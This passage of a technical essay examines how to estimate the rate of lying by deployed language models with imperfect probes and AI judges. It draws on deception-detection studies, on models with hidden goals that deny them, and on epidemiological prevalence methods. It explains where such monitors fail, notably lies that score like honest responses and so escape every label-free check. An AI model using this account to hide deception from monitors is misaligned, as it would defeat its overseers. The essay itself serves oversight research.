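- The context may change the model's beliefs. A model playing a company's spokesperson may believe the company's story while in that role, so the detector learns to spot the role.

If these explanations are right, part of the 0.95 reflects agreement with wrong labels, and some apparent failures on new types are not failures to detect lies. But Hopkins and colleagues did not test the explanations directly. Detectors that learned the surface features of each setting could produce the same pattern even if every label were correct.

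Cooney and colleagues found similar problems in a part of Liars' Bench where a model answers a question correctly under neutral prompts but incorrectly when the user seems to want to cause harm. When they had another model check the answer key, it disagreed with the key for 34% of the examples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. A model could easily change its answer to an ambiguous question without lying, though a disputed key doesn't prove that the label is wrong.

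### How label errors change the corrected estimate

Suppose a share e of the "lies" in a validation set are really honest responses, and the detector flags them as rarely as it flags other honest responses. The measured sensitivity is then

(1 − e)·Se + e(1 − Sp).

Adding the specificity to the measured sensitivity and subtracting one gives a measured J of (1 − e) times the true J. The correction divides by this smaller number, so the estimate is the true prevalence divided by 1 − e.

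If a quarter of the validation examples labeled as lies are honest, the example detector's sensitivity is measured as 0.68 instead of 0.90, and the corrected estimate is a third too high, so a true lying rate of 2% is estimated as 2.7%. The quarter is only an illustration, because Hopkins and colleagues do not report how many of the changed labels went from lie to honest. If all of the disputed "lies" in Liars' Bench were honest, the estimate would be about 50% too high.

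Lies among the "honest" examples have the opposite effect, because the detector's correct flags on them count as false positives. When lies are rare, even a few mislabeled examples matter. If 0.74% of the labels were wrong in each class, as estimated for *Telling FIBS*, the example detector's measured false positive rate would rise from 1% to about 1.7%. The corrected estimate would then be 1.3% when the true lying rate is 2%.

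These calculations assume that the detector reacts to the lie itself. If it reacts to the prompt that produced the lie, it also flags honest responses to that prompt, so mislabelled examples no longer lower the measured sensitivity. Suppose such a detector flags 90% of all responses to prompts that tell the model to lie, but only 45% of lies told without such a prompt. If all the lies in deployment are uninstructed and the specificity is 0.99, the corrected estimate is about half the true prevalence. Measuring specificity would reveal the problem only if the honest examples came from the same prompts as the lies, as in the shared-persona test by von Klinski and colleagues.

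*Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in research on misaligned AI, reports a related test on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes. The probes often flagged sarcasm, deliberately wrong answers in a game, and deceptive lines that the model was only reciting or translating. The paper counts these as honest because the model had no intention to deceive. Cooney and colleagues' definition doesn't require that intention, so under it a deliberately wrong answer in a game could be a lie, in which case flagging it would be correct. Flagging a translated lie is more clearly an error, because the model is not making the claim itself.

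### Validation sets favour lies that can be verified

Cooney and colleagues point out that building a validation set is circular. To show that a response is a lie, researchers have to show that the model believed something else, which is itself a form of lie detection. The set can therefore include only lies that some method can expose in at least one setting. Other lies are either missing from the set or labelled as honest.

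*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* includes a numerical example of the same problem in medicine. Researchers compare a new test, which detects 80% of cases, with a reference test that detects only half of them but never gives a false positive. If the two tests miss cases independently, the comparison gives the new test's correct sensitivity of 80%. If they tend to detect the same cases, with a correlation of 0.4, the new test seems to detect 96% of cases, but it would detect only 64% of those the reference test misses.

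The comparison also counts those missed cases as healthy, which lowers the new test's measured specificity from 90% to 84%. A researcher who used the measured error rates to correct a survey of the same population would get a prevalence of 10%, the share of people the reference test would have identified, instead of 20%. Similarly, if researchers can verify only half of a model's lies and label the rest as honest, the correction can at best estimate how often the model tells verifiable lies.

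Leaving doubtful responses out of the validation set keeps unverified lies from lowering the measured specificity, but the measured sensitivity can still be too high. If specificity is 99% and the true sensitivity is 80%, using a sensitivity of 96% makes the corrected estimate about 17% too low.

*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compares two established methods for correcting a new test's measured error rates. Both require the reference test's sensitivity and specificity. To use either method for lie detection, researchers would need to know what share of lies their verification method misses, but they have no complete set of lies to measure it on.

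The size of the bias depends on how much the detector and the verification method rely on the same evidence. It was large for the judge that Cooney and colleagues tested, which read the same reasoning they had used to verify the lies. It may be smaller when researchers verify a lie by asking the question again without pressure, because a probe that reads the original response does not see the second answer. But this method only reveals beliefs that the model will state. If a model denied a hidden goal in every context, researchers would have no truthful answer to compare its denials with, and people labelling its responses in deployment would have the same problem.

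## False positives on honest traffic

When lies are rare, a small loss of specificity distorts the corrected estimate more than a complete loss of sensitivity. Suppose a model lies in 0.1% of its responses, and the example detector's specificity falls from 0.99 to 0.985 while its sensitivity stays at 0.90. Among 100,000 responses, the detector catches 90 of the 100 lies and wrongly flags about 1,500 honest responses. The correction, still based on a specificity of 0.99, subtracts only 1,000 false alarms and divides the rest by 0.89. The result is about 660 lies, or 0.66%, more than six times the true rate.

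If the detector instead missed every lie, the estimate would fall from 0.1% to zero, an error of 0.1 percentage points. The half-point loss of specificity causes a larger error, 0.56 points, because it raises the false alarm rate on honest traffic, which is almost all of the traffic, while a loss of sensitivity affects only the lies. If specificity rose to 0.995 rather than fell, the estimate would be −0.46%.

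### What honest traffic contains

Like sensitivity, the false positive rate is an average:

1 − Sp = Σ vₖ·fₖ,

where vₖ is the share of honest responses that belong to kind k, and fₖ is the share of those that the detector flags. The honest half of a validation set often consists of short, correct answers to simple questions. Ordinary traffic is much more varied.

Honest traffic includes sincere mistakes. Under Cooney and colleagues' definition, a false statement is honest if the model believes it, but a detector that partly responds to falsehood may still flag it. Suppose 5% of honest responses contain a mistake and the detector flags 20% of those, but only 1% of the rest. Its false positive rate is then 1.95%, and a correction that assumes 1% gives an estimate about one percentage point too high. These numbers are invented, because researchers often remove mistakes before testing. von Klinski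 and colleagues discarded every question that the model got wrong when acting as an ordinary assistant. This suited their aim of testing whether probes can recover what a model knows, but it leaves open how often the probes would flag mistakes.

A probe that correctly detects known falsehoods may also flag fiction, which is a false positive if the developer counts stories as honest. Smith and colleagues compare a role-playing model to an actor or a novelist, who knowingly says false things to an audience that expects fiction. Even true statements can look dishonest in an unusual context. In one test by von Klinski and colleagues, the prompt contained a series of wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewarded them, which made the correct answer to the next question less likely than the wrong one. One of the probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.40 on this test, so it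 tended to score correct answers as more dishonest than wrong ones. The study doesn't report false positive rates, so it doesn't show how many honest answers the probe would flag at a working threshold.

Long conversations give a detector more chances to make a mistake. If it scores every turn and flags a conversation when any turn exceeds the threshold, a false positive rate of 0.1% per turn becomes about 1% over 10 turns and 5% over 50, assuming the errors are independent. The model's activations may also change as the conversation goes on. Lampinen and colleagues, cited by von Klinski and colleagues, found that a model's internal representation of truth can drift a long way during a conversation.

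In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth and colleagues monitored AI agents by adding a question after each action and having a probe read the activations at the agent's reply. On shorter tasks, they could ask whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for. On longer tasks, general questions like this caused false positives, so they asked specifically about a hidden side task. This works if the developer knows what to look for, which is less likely when the aim is to estimate how often a model lies in general.

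False positives do not always rise on unfamiliar data. The same study compared two fine-tuned models that gave identical denials of a hidden goal, where one model had the goal and the other did not. The larger probe, with its threshold carried over from the original dataset, flagged 94% of the false denials and only 3% of the true ones. But if a model lied in 0.1% of its responses, a probe with these rates would still raise about 32 false alarms for every lie it caught, so the developer would need to know the false positive rate very precisely.

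### Responses from a different model

The clearest evidence that a lie detector's specificity can fall sharply comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues' study of preference learning, in which probes select responses for closer review during training. The researchers trained the probes on DolusChat responses already written by people or leading commercial models. On other DolusChat responses, the false positive rate stayed below 3% at 90% sensitivity for every model with more than a billion parameters.

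Hollinsworth and colleagues then took the probes trained on the ready-made text and tested them on responses that the tested model had generated itself. The prompts came from the same dataset, so the main difference was the source of the responses. At high sensitivity settings, the probe for the 8B model flagged more than half of that model's truthful responses. They suggest that the ready-made responses had given the probe a cleaner signal because they were shorter and followed instructions better.

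The opposite mismatch, in which a probe trained on the model's own responses was tested on ready-made text, caused nearly as many false positives for the 70B model. When the training and test responses both came from the 70B model, false positives stayed low up to a sensitivity of 90%. The specificity a developer measures on another model's text may therefore be a poor estimate of the probe's specificity on the model in use.

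Changing the dataset had a similar effect. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on MASK and used them on DolusChat, the false positive rate on Qwen models exceeded 30% at a sensitivity of 90%. Yet the models trained with these probes had about as much undetected deception as those trained with DolusChat probes, so a developer who checked only for missed lies could have concluded that the MASK probes worked well.

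The extra false positives would badly distort a prevalence estimate. If a developer expected a false positive rate of 3% and the actual rate was 30%, the corrected estimate would be 32% for a model that lied in 2% of its responses and 31% for a model that never lied.

Hollinsworth and colleagues chose these thresholds to catch nearly all lies. A stricter threshold would flag fewer honest responses, but it can also make the correction less stable. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, tested probes on one model's activations as it processed transcripts of agents based on Google's Gemini. One probe had an AUROC of 0.979 for detecting falsification. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive transcripts at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%.

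J therefore falls from about 0.55 at the looser threshold to 0.18 at the stricter one, if the rates for turns and whole transcripts are treated as comparable. If the false positive rate in deployment were 50% higher than expected, the corrected estimate would be about 1.8 percentage points too high at the looser threshold and 2.8 points too high at the stricter one. The error is larger at the stricter threshold, even though it produces fewer false alarms, because the correction magnifies each unexpected one three times as much.

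### A probe built for Gemini

Some of the most realistic measurements come from probes that detect misuse rather than lies. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Its findings informed the probes Google uses in its public Gemini products.

They chose each probe's threshold using short prompts, then tested it on four kinds of harmless prompt. The table compares the probe they selected for further study, a simpler linear probe, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a judge.

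| Harmless prompts | Selected probe | Linear probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short coding prompts | 0.7% | 1.01% | 0.3% |
| Very long coding prompts | 1.23% | 13.55% | 0.7% |
| Short cybersecurity questions | 6.71% | 16.78% | 14.09% |
| Cybersecurity conversations with several turns | 11.48% | 75.41% | 19.67% |

The very long prompts average over 900,000 tokens and are real coding requests with large amounts of code attached. The linear probe keeps a running average of its scores across the text and compares the highest value with the threshold, so a longer prompt has more chances to exceed it. Another linear probe, which averaged its scores over the whole prompt, flagged only 0.5% of the long harmless prompts, but it missed 99% of the attacks hidden in long prompts because averaging diluted their high scores.

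The cybersecurity questions are deliberately difficult. They include harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as asking how a famous data breach happened. Requests to summarize a fraud trial or analyze a bluff in poker would test a lie detector in a similar way. The multi-turn conversations are synthetic, and there are probably only 61 of them, since every percentage in that row of results is a multiple of 1/61. The 11.48% would then be seven conversations, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 22%.

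These results show how the false positive rate can change without any change in the probe. If all traffic were ordinary short prompts, the selected probe would flag 0.7% of it. If one prompt in 20 became a harmless question about cybersecurity, perhaps after a large hack made the news, the rate would rise to 1.0%. A developer who kept using the old rate would overestimate misuse by about 0.3 percentage points. The increase may not matter much for blocking attacks. When Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold, they gave false alarms on the difficult questions much less weight than those on ordinary prompts, but a prevalence estimate has to count both equally.

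### The Santa Clara antibody survey

Epidemiologists argued publicly over the same problem at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In early April 2020, a team led from Stanford tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for coronavirus antibodies, and 50 tested positive. After weighting the sample to resemble the county's population, the team estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had antibodies. Gelman and Carpenter recount in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (2020) that this implied 50 to 85 times as many infections as confirmed cases, and that the virus killed 0.12% to 0.2% of the people it infected. Estimates from areas with outbreaks were much higher, at 0.5% to 1%.

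The raw positive rate was only 1.5%, so the conclusion depended on how many of the 50 positives were false. In earlier trials, the test had given two false positives on 401 samples known to be negative. At that rate, about 17 of the 50 positives would be false, but two false positives are too few to measure the rate precisely. Gelman told The Stanford Daily that the specificity could have been 98.5%, which was within the study's confidence interval. In that case, testing 3,330 uninfected people would produce about 50 positives on average. Gelman's point was that the survey could not rule out that nobody in the county had been infected, though he didn't believe this was true.

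The team responded by collecting more data on specificity. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) reports that it added 2,953 measurements, for a total of 3,324 negative samples, of which 16 had tested positive. With a false positive rate of 0.48% and a sensitivity of 82.8%, the correction gives

(0.0150 − 0.0048) / (0.828 + 0.9952 − 1) ≈ 1.2%.

The final version, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021), reports this figure with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 1.8%. Weighting for demographics raised it to 2.8%, with an interval from 1.3% to 4.2%.

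Other local samples from the same month suggested a lower prevalence. *SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence and neutralizing activity in donor and patient blood* found antibodies in one of 1,000 blood donors (0.1%) and one of 387 hospital patients (0.26%) in the San Francisco Bay Area. Neither group is representative of Santa Clara County, but if the prevalence among the people surveyed there had been 0.1%, a specificity of 98.6% would have been enough to produce all 50 positives.

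The 3,324 negative samples came from 13 separate studies, and the revised analysis combined them as if the test had the same specificity in each. The counts listed in Gelman's (2020) *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* make that assumption doubtful. One study had no false positives in 1,102 samples, although about five would be expected at the pooled rate of 0.48%. Another had four in 150 samples, where fewer than one would be expected. Seven studies had no false positives in 2,412 samples, while the other six had 16 in 912. Pooling gives a precise average, but the Santa Clara estimate depends on the test's specificity in that survey.

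### Letting specificity vary between sites

Gelman and Carpenter use the same equation for the share of positive tests as the Rogan–Gladen correction, but they estimate the prevalence, sensitivity and specificity together. They do this with Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior distribution for each unknown and updates it using the data. The estimated prevalence can't go below zero, and the final interval reflects uncertainty about the error rates.

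Assuming constant error rates, the data from the team's original report give a 95% interval of 0 to 1.8% for the prevalence. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) finds that the distribution for Santa Clara can even have two peaks, one of them at zero. This means, roughly, that the data fit whether most of the county's positives were real or almost none were.

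Gelman and Carpenter then let each study j have its own specificity:

logit(Spⱼ) ~ Normal(μ, σ),

where logit(x) = ln[x/(1 − x)]. The mean μ describes a typical study, and σ describes how much studies differ. The Santa Clara survey is another draw from the same distribution, so the other studies provide information about its specificity without determining it. If σ is zero, every study has the same specificity and the model pools all the data, as the revised analysis did. Sensitivity gets a similar distribution of its own.

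These are the resulting intervals, including one from Gelman's earlier post for the pooled data. None of them adjusts for demographics.

| Assumption | Data | 95% interval for prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Constant error rates | Original report | 0 to 1.8% |
| Constant error rates | Revised report | 0.7% to 1.9% |
| Varying error rates, weak priors | Revised report | 0 to 16% |
| Varying error rates, stronger priors | Revised report | 0.1% to 2.1% |

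An upper limit of 16% is strange when only 1.5% of people tested positive. It is that high because only three studies measured sensitivity, too few to show how much it varies, so the model allowed for the possibility that the test had missed most infections in Santa Clara. The stronger priors give less weight to large differences in error rates between studies, which brings the upper limit down to 2.1%. The lower limit is still close to zero, mostly because specificity remains uncertain.

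Gelman and Carpenter acknowledge that the result depends on the priors. But constant specificity is an even stronger assumption, and it gives a narrower interval than the data justify. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* similarly found that the probability that a positive test in Santa Clara was correct could have been almost anything between 0 and 1.

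A developer could use the same model for a lie detector, treating each collection of honest responses as a study and deployment as a new study. The interval would then account for variation between collections, which the usual variance formula leaves out. Its width would not shrink to zero as the collections grew, because the false positive rate in deployment would still be uncertain even if the rate in every earlier collection were known exactly.

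That interval could be very wide. With the stronger priors, the typical σ for the specificity of the antibody test was 0.72. On the same scale, the standard deviation of the four rates for the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected is about 1.4. If a new kind of traffic came from a distribution with that spread, its false positive rate would fall between about 0.7% and 11% two-thirds of the time. This probably exaggerates the variation in ordinary traffic, since two of the four sets were designed to be difficult. The model also assumes that deployment resembles the collections as much as they resemble each other. Gelman and Carpenter warn that if a new study has unusual measurement properties, the analysis needs more information or further assumptions.

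### Measuring specificity on real traffic

In one respect, specificity is easier to measure than sensitivity. If a model lies in 0.1% of its responses, a random sample of 10,000 contains about 9,990 honest responses and only 10 lies. The honest responses all come from the deployed model and include long conversations, fiction and sincere mistakes in about the same proportions as real traffic, so a developer doesn't have to guess what honest traffic looks like or prompt a model to produce it.

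To count the false alarms, reviewers have to label only the responses the detector flags, which is about 109 of the 10,000 at a specificity of 0.99. They don't need an exact count of the honest responses, because it barely changes the false positive rate. With 100 false alarms, the rate is 1.00% if the sample contains 10 lies and 1.01% if it contains 100.

But someone has to review the flags. If the developer assumed that the whole sample was honest, the measured false positive rate would equal the flag rate, and the corrected estimate would be zero however often the model lied. The reviewers also have to be accurate. If they mistook five of the 100 false alarms for lies, the measured false positive rate would be 0.95% and the corrected estimate would be 0.16% instead of 0.1%.

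The main obstacle is measuring specificity precisely enough. An error in specificity changes the estimated prevalence by about the size of the error divided by J. To keep that change within a quarter of the true prevalence π, the developer must know specificity to within J·π/4. The last column below shows how many honest responses the example detector must be tested on to reduce the standard error of its measured specificity to that level.

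| True prevalence | Largest acceptable error in specificity (percentage points) | Honest responses needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.45 | 500 |
| 0.5% | 0.11 | 8,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.022 | 200,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.0022 | 20 million |

The number of honest responses needed is inversely proportional to the square of the prevalence, so a model that lies a tenth as often requires a hundred times as many. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would require about a tenth as many as the example detector, provided it still caught 90% of lies. At a prevalence of 0.1%, reviewers would have to check about 2,000 false alarms with the example detector, or 20 with the better one.

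Even a sample this large measures specificity only for the period it covers. In the example based on Kramár and colleagues' probe, a change in 5% of the traffic raised the false positive rate by 0.3 percentage points. That increase is more than 13 times the acceptable error for a model that lies in 0.1% of its responses.

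## What unlabelled deployment data can reveal

Running a detector is cheap, so a developer can apply it to millions of deployed responses without labelling any of them. This gives a very precise flag rate, but the flag rate depends on three unknown quantities:

q = π·Se′ + (1 − π)(1 − Sp′).

### One flag rate, many lying rates

In the running example, the flag rate is 1.16% when the detector catches only 9% of lies. Every row of this table produces that same flag rate.

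| Prevalence | Se′ | Sp′ | Flagged lies per 10,000 responses | False alarms per 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 0.90 | 0.99 | 16 | 100 |
| 2% | 0.09 | 0.99 | 18 | 98 |
| 0% | any | 0.9884 | 0 | 116 |
| 50% | 0.0116 | 0.9884 | 58 | 58 |

A developer who saw 116 flags in 10,000 responses could not tell these cases apart, and a larger sample with the same flag rate would not help. In the last row, the detector flags lies and honest responses equally often, so the flag rate would be 1.16% at any lying rate. Unless the developer can put limits on Se′ and Sp′, any lying rate is consistent with the flag rate.

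Scores contain more information than flags, but they also add unknowns. Suppose the developer sorts the scores into ten ranges and calculates the share of responses in each. The ten shares add up to one, so only nine are independent. But there are 19 unknowns, made up of nine shares for lies, nine for honest responses and the prevalence. Using more ranges increases the shortfall. Lipton and colleagues and Tasche point out that solving this problem requires assuming that something carries over from the labelled data.

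### Methods that assume each class behaves as before

The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that Se′ = Se and Sp′ = Sp. Several more sophisticated methods make nearly the same assumption.

Lipton and colleagues call theirs black-box shift estimation. It starts from the share of validation responses with each combination of true label and detector output. In the validation set from the running example, flagged lies make up 45% of responses, flagged honest responses 0.5%, unflagged lies 5% and unflagged honest responses 49.5%. Let w₁ be the prevalence of lies in deployment divided by their prevalence in validation, and w₀ the same ratio for honest responses. With the original flag rate of 2.78%,

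0.45w₁ + 0.005w₀ = 0.0278

0.05w₁ + 0.495w₀ = 0.9722.

The solution is w₁ = 0.04 and w₀ = 1.96. Half of the validation responses are lies, so the estimated prevalence is 0.04 × 50% = 2%, the same as the Rogan–Gladen correction gives.

The method also works with more than two classes, so a developer could treat instructed and spontaneous lies as separate classes and estimate how common each is. But every class that occurs in deployment must also occur in the validation set, and the detector's outputs must distinguish between the classes. With honest responses as the third class, a yes-or-no flag isn't enough, and the detector would need at least three possible outputs, such as low, medium and high scores.

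Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) popularised an expectation-maximisation (EM) method that estimates prevalence from the probability that each response is a lie. It starts with probabilities that are correct for the validation set and averages them over the deployed responses to get a first estimate. It then adjusts each response's odds of being a lie to match this estimate, averages the resulting probabilities, and repeats until the estimate stops changing.

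The running example shows how this works using only flags. On the validation set, a flagged response has a 98.9% chance of being a lie and an unflagged one has a 9.2% chance. With a flag rate of 2.78%, the average probability of a lie is 11.7% at first. The next three averages are 3.8%, 2.6% and 2.2%, and the estimate settles at 2%. With a flag rate of 1.16%, it would settle at 0.18%, the same estimate that the Rogan–Gladen correction gives.

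A third approach is to match score distributions. The developer makes one histogram of scores for the lies in the validation data and another for the honest responses, then mixes them in different proportions to find the mixture closest to the histogram of deployed scores. The proportion of lies in that mixture is the estimate. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) describes two versions, HDy and DyS, which differ in how they measure similarity.

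A method is Fisher consistent if it would give exactly the right answer with data on the whole population instead of a sample. Tasche found that the Rogan–Gladen correction and the EM method are Fisher consistent under prior probability shift. CDE-Iterate is not, so it can settle on the wrong figure even with unlimited data, although earlier experiments had suggested that it worked at least as well as the correction. It repeatedly adjusts the classifier's threshold to suit its latest estimate, then uses the raw count of flags.

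The EM method has a slight advantage over the correction because it stays consistent when the score distributions of both classes change, provided that the ratio between them at each score stays the same. This doesn't help when only the distribution for lies changes, because the ratio then changes too.

### Methods that assume something else

A developer could also average the calibrated probabilities and skip the EM method's later steps. This assumes that a response with given features is as likely to be a lie in deployment as it was in validation. The assumption might be reasonable if users start asking about different topics but the model is as likely as before to lie on each one. It fails if the validation set contains far more lies than ordinary traffic, which is why the first average in the example was 11.7% instead of 2%.

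Some researchers have proposed training classifiers specifically for counting, so that their errors cancel out and the raw count needs no correction. Tasche (2016), in *Does quantification without adjustments work?*, found that this can work in principle, but only if the prevalence is the same or nearly the same in the training and deployment data.

Lee and colleagues list the assumptions behind five ways of estimating a true rate from an AI judge's verdicts. This table applies all five to the running example, where the true rate is 2% and half of the validation responses are lies.

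| Estimate | What it assumes | Error rates unchanged | Se′ = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | Flags are as common as lies | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| Share of lies in the validation set | Prevalence is the same | 50% | 50% |
| Flag rate plus the average error on the validation set | The average error is the same | 7.3% | 5.7% |
| Average of the calibrated probabilities | The chance that a flagged or unflagged response is a lie is the same | 11.7% | 10.2% |
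| Rogan–Gladen correction | Sensitivity and specificity are the same | 2.0% | 0.18% |

When sensitivity falls, all five are wrong. The raw flag rate comes closest, but only because false alarms offset some of the missed lies.

Lee and colleagues argue that the correction's assumption suits AI judges, because developers normally use the same judge with the same prompt on both datasets. This is a good reason to prefer it to the other four when the prevalence changes. But Fiedler's test showed that one judge can have very different error rates on different models' answers.

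They acknowledge that response length, style or type of prompt could affect the judge differently in the two datasets. They suggest measuring error rates separately for, say, short and long responses, correcting each group's estimate and then combining the results. That could work for differences a developer can observe in deployment, such as length, but not for differences in how subtle the lies are, because the developer doesn't know which responses are lies.

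### Experiments with different kinds of change

González and colleagues compared several of these methods under controlled changes. They trained classifiers on sets of 5,000 labelled Amazon reviews to tell positive from negative, then estimated the share of positive reviews in test samples of about 500. The table gives average errors, in percentage points, across changes in both directions.

| Change from training to test | Raw count | Correction | Averaged probabilities | Score matching (DyS) | EM |
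|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of positive reviews changes by 50 points | 17 | 9 | 16 | 3 | 3 |
| All reviews switch between books and electronics, and half are positive throughout | 9 | 12 | 6 | 15 | 16 |
| Mix of books and electronics changes by 50 points, and positive reviews fall from 50% to 25% | 8 | 3 | 11 | 3 | 2 |

The correction's average error of 9 points in the top row is misleadingly high. Its largest errors came from training sets in which only 2% of reviews were positive or 2% negative, which made the estimated error rates unreliable. Without these extreme cases, it did about as well as score matching.

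The EM method was the best or nearly the best when prevalence changed, but the worst when only the type of product changed. Averaging probabilities did best in that last case and badly in the others. To choose the right method, a developer would therefore need to know what kind of change had occurred, but González and colleagues say there is no general way to find out reliably.

Of their experiments, the one with hidden subgroups most resembles a change in the kinds of lies a model tells. They give the example of biologists who count plankton in broad groups, where a group may become more common because only one of its species has. In the experiment, two-thirds of the positive training reviews came from one product category. They changed the share of positive reviews in the test samples by adding or removing positive reviews only from that category.

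All the methods that correct for errors did worse than when the mix of subgroups within each class stayed the same, and González and colleagues conclude that correction can do harm here. The raw count and the averaged probabilities improved, because two of their errors partly cancelled out. If the methods had treated the subgroups as separate classes, the change would have been ordinary prior probability shift. Doing this for lie detection would require labelled examples of each kind of lie.

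The researchers also changed how many stars a review needed to count as positive, and every method got worse as the difference between the two definitions grew. The equivalent for a lie detector would be counting role-play as lying in validation but not in deployment.

Product reviews are quite different from lies, and positive reviews made up at least a quarter of the test samples in the experiments on product categories and subgroups. The sizes of these errors are therefore little evidence of how accurately a developer could estimate a lying rate of 2%.

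### Checks that need no labels

A developer can use unlabelled data to test any predictions that follow from assuming prior probability shift. A clearly negative estimate is one warning sign that the assumption may be wrong. It tends to appear only when false positives have become less common than expected and lies are rare or hard to detect. Tasche notes that it can also come from badly estimated error rates.

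Another check is to compare corrected estimates from several classifiers, which can be created by changing the threshold on a single detector. Under prior probability shift, every classifier that is better or worse than chance should give the same corrected estimate, apart from sampling error. Tasche therefore suggests treating a significant disagreement as a sign that the assumption of prior probability shift is wrong.

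In the score model, where honest responses average 0, spontaneous lies 1.0 and instructed lies 3.6, this check could work. If 2% of the AI's responses are lies, all of them spontaneous, the corrected estimate is 0.18% at a threshold of 2.33 and 0.82% at a threshold of 1.00. But the developer would need about 37,000 deployed responses and as many honest validation responses for this difference to reach two standard errors. With only 500 honest validation responses, the estimate at the lower threshold has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the developer couldn't distinguish the difference from noise.

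Even a clear disagreement between the estimates at the two thresholds doesn't show what has changed. Suppose instead that the model lies in 0.11% of its responses, all the lies resemble instructed ones, and honest responses score 0.024 higher than in validation. The estimates would again be 0.18% and 0.82%. The developer would know that the assumption was wrong, but not whether the true rate was 2% or 0.11%.

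A more thorough check uses all the scores at once. Let f₁ and f₀ be the score distributions of the validation lies and honest responses. Under prior probability shift, the distribution of deployed scores must be

g = π·f₁ + (1 − π)·f₀

for some value of π. The developer can find the value that fits best and test whether the remaining differences are larger than chance would explain. If no value fits, at least one of the two classes has changed.

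This also requires a lot of data when lies are rare. In the score model, replacing 2% of honest responses with spontaneous lies changes the share of scores below any given value by at most 0.8 percentage points. With 10,000 deployed responses and 500 honest validation responses, that gap would have to be at least about 6 points to be significant in a standard test comparing the two sets of scores.

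Lipton and colleagues propose a test that compares the detector's outputs in validation and deployment to see whether the prevalence has changed. The test assumes that the detector's error rates on lies and on honest responses have stayed the same, so it can't be used to check them. Suppose the detector always flags 1% of honest responses. If the model used to lie in 2% of its responses and the detector caught 90% of the lies, the flag rate was 2.78%. If the model now lies in 22.25% of its responses and the detector catches 9% of the lies, the flag rate is still 2.78%, so comparing the two rates would suggest that nothing had changed.

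### Lies that score like honest responses

No check on the scores can detect lies that have the same score distribution as honest responses. If honest responses keep the distribution f₀ and the deployed lies have it too, then

g = π·f₀ + (1 − π)·f₀ = f₀

for every value of π. The deployed scores look exactly like those of a model that never lies.

At each threshold, the flag rate then equals the false positive rate from the validation set, so the corrected estimate is zero. The estimates are therefore the same at every threshold, apart from sampling error. That error will make some of them slightly negative, which should not worry the developer. The mixture test also shows a perfect fit, because f₀ is a mixture with no lies in it.

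The EM method fares no better. Tasche (2021), in *Minimising quantifier variance under prior probability shift*, gives the conditions under which the maximum likelihood estimate, which the EM method computes, is exactly zero. The average of f₁/f₀ over the deployed responses must be no more than 1, and the average of f₀/f₁ must be greater than 1. When the deployed scores follow f₀, the expected value of f₁/f₀ is

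∫ (f₁/f₀)·f₀ = ∫ f₁ = 1,

and the expected value of f₀/f₁ is greater than 1 unless f₁ and f₀ are identical. With unlimited data, the estimate is therefore zero whether the model never lies or lies in half its responses.

The same problem can hide only some of the lies. Suppose a share λ of deployed lies score like validation lies and the rest score like honest responses. The deployed scores then follow

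g = πλ·f₁ + (1 − πλ)·f₀.

This is a valid mixture, so every check passes, but the estimate is πλ instead of π. In the running example, a sensitivity of 0.09 could mean that 9% of the lies score like instructed lies and the other 91% score like honest responses. The estimate would then be 0.18% at every threshold. The checks can reveal the fall in sensitivity if the missed lies score a little higher than honest responses, as in the score model, but not if they score the same.

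Some real probes come close to this blind spot. For example, Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes trained on ready-made text did barely better than chance at distinguishing spontaneous lies from truthful responses to the same scenario. This suggests that a developer would need a great deal of data to tell the two distributions apart, though it doesn't prove that they are the same.

### Combining two detectors

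In 1980, Hui and Walter described a method for estimating a disease's prevalence and the error rates of diagnostic tests together, without knowing who is ill. It requires two tests and two populations with different prevalences, such as patients at a specialist clinic and people at a routine screening.

For lie detection, the tests could be a probe and a judge, and the populations could be customer service conversations and coding sessions. In each population, the developer measures the share of responses flagged by both detectors, by only the probe, by only the judge and by neither. The four shares add up to one, so each population provides three independent figures, or six in total. There are also six unknowns: a sensitivity and a specificity for each detector, and a prevalence for each population.

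The method assumes that each detector has the same error rates in both populations. It also assumes that the detectors make their errors independently, so that among lies, for instance, the judge is no more likely to miss those that the probe misses. With probe A and judge B, the share of responses that both flag is then

π·Se_A·Se_B + (1 − π)(1 − Sp_A)(1 − Sp_B).

The other combinations have similar equations. If the prevalences differ and both detectors perform better than chance, the six equations determine all six unknowns. This seems to solve the problem, since the developer gets the error rates in deployment without labelling anything.

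But the detectors will probably not make errors independently. A judge that reads the text has trouble spotting half-truths and misleading omissions, and a probe probably does too if the model processes them much like honest statements. Suppose half the lies in each population are blatant and half are subtle, and each detector flags 90% of the blatant lies but only 1% of the subtle ones and 1% of honest responses. Each detector then has a true sensitivity of 45.5%. If their errors were independent, about 21% of lies would be flagged by both, but the figure is about 41% because both catch most of the blatant lies.

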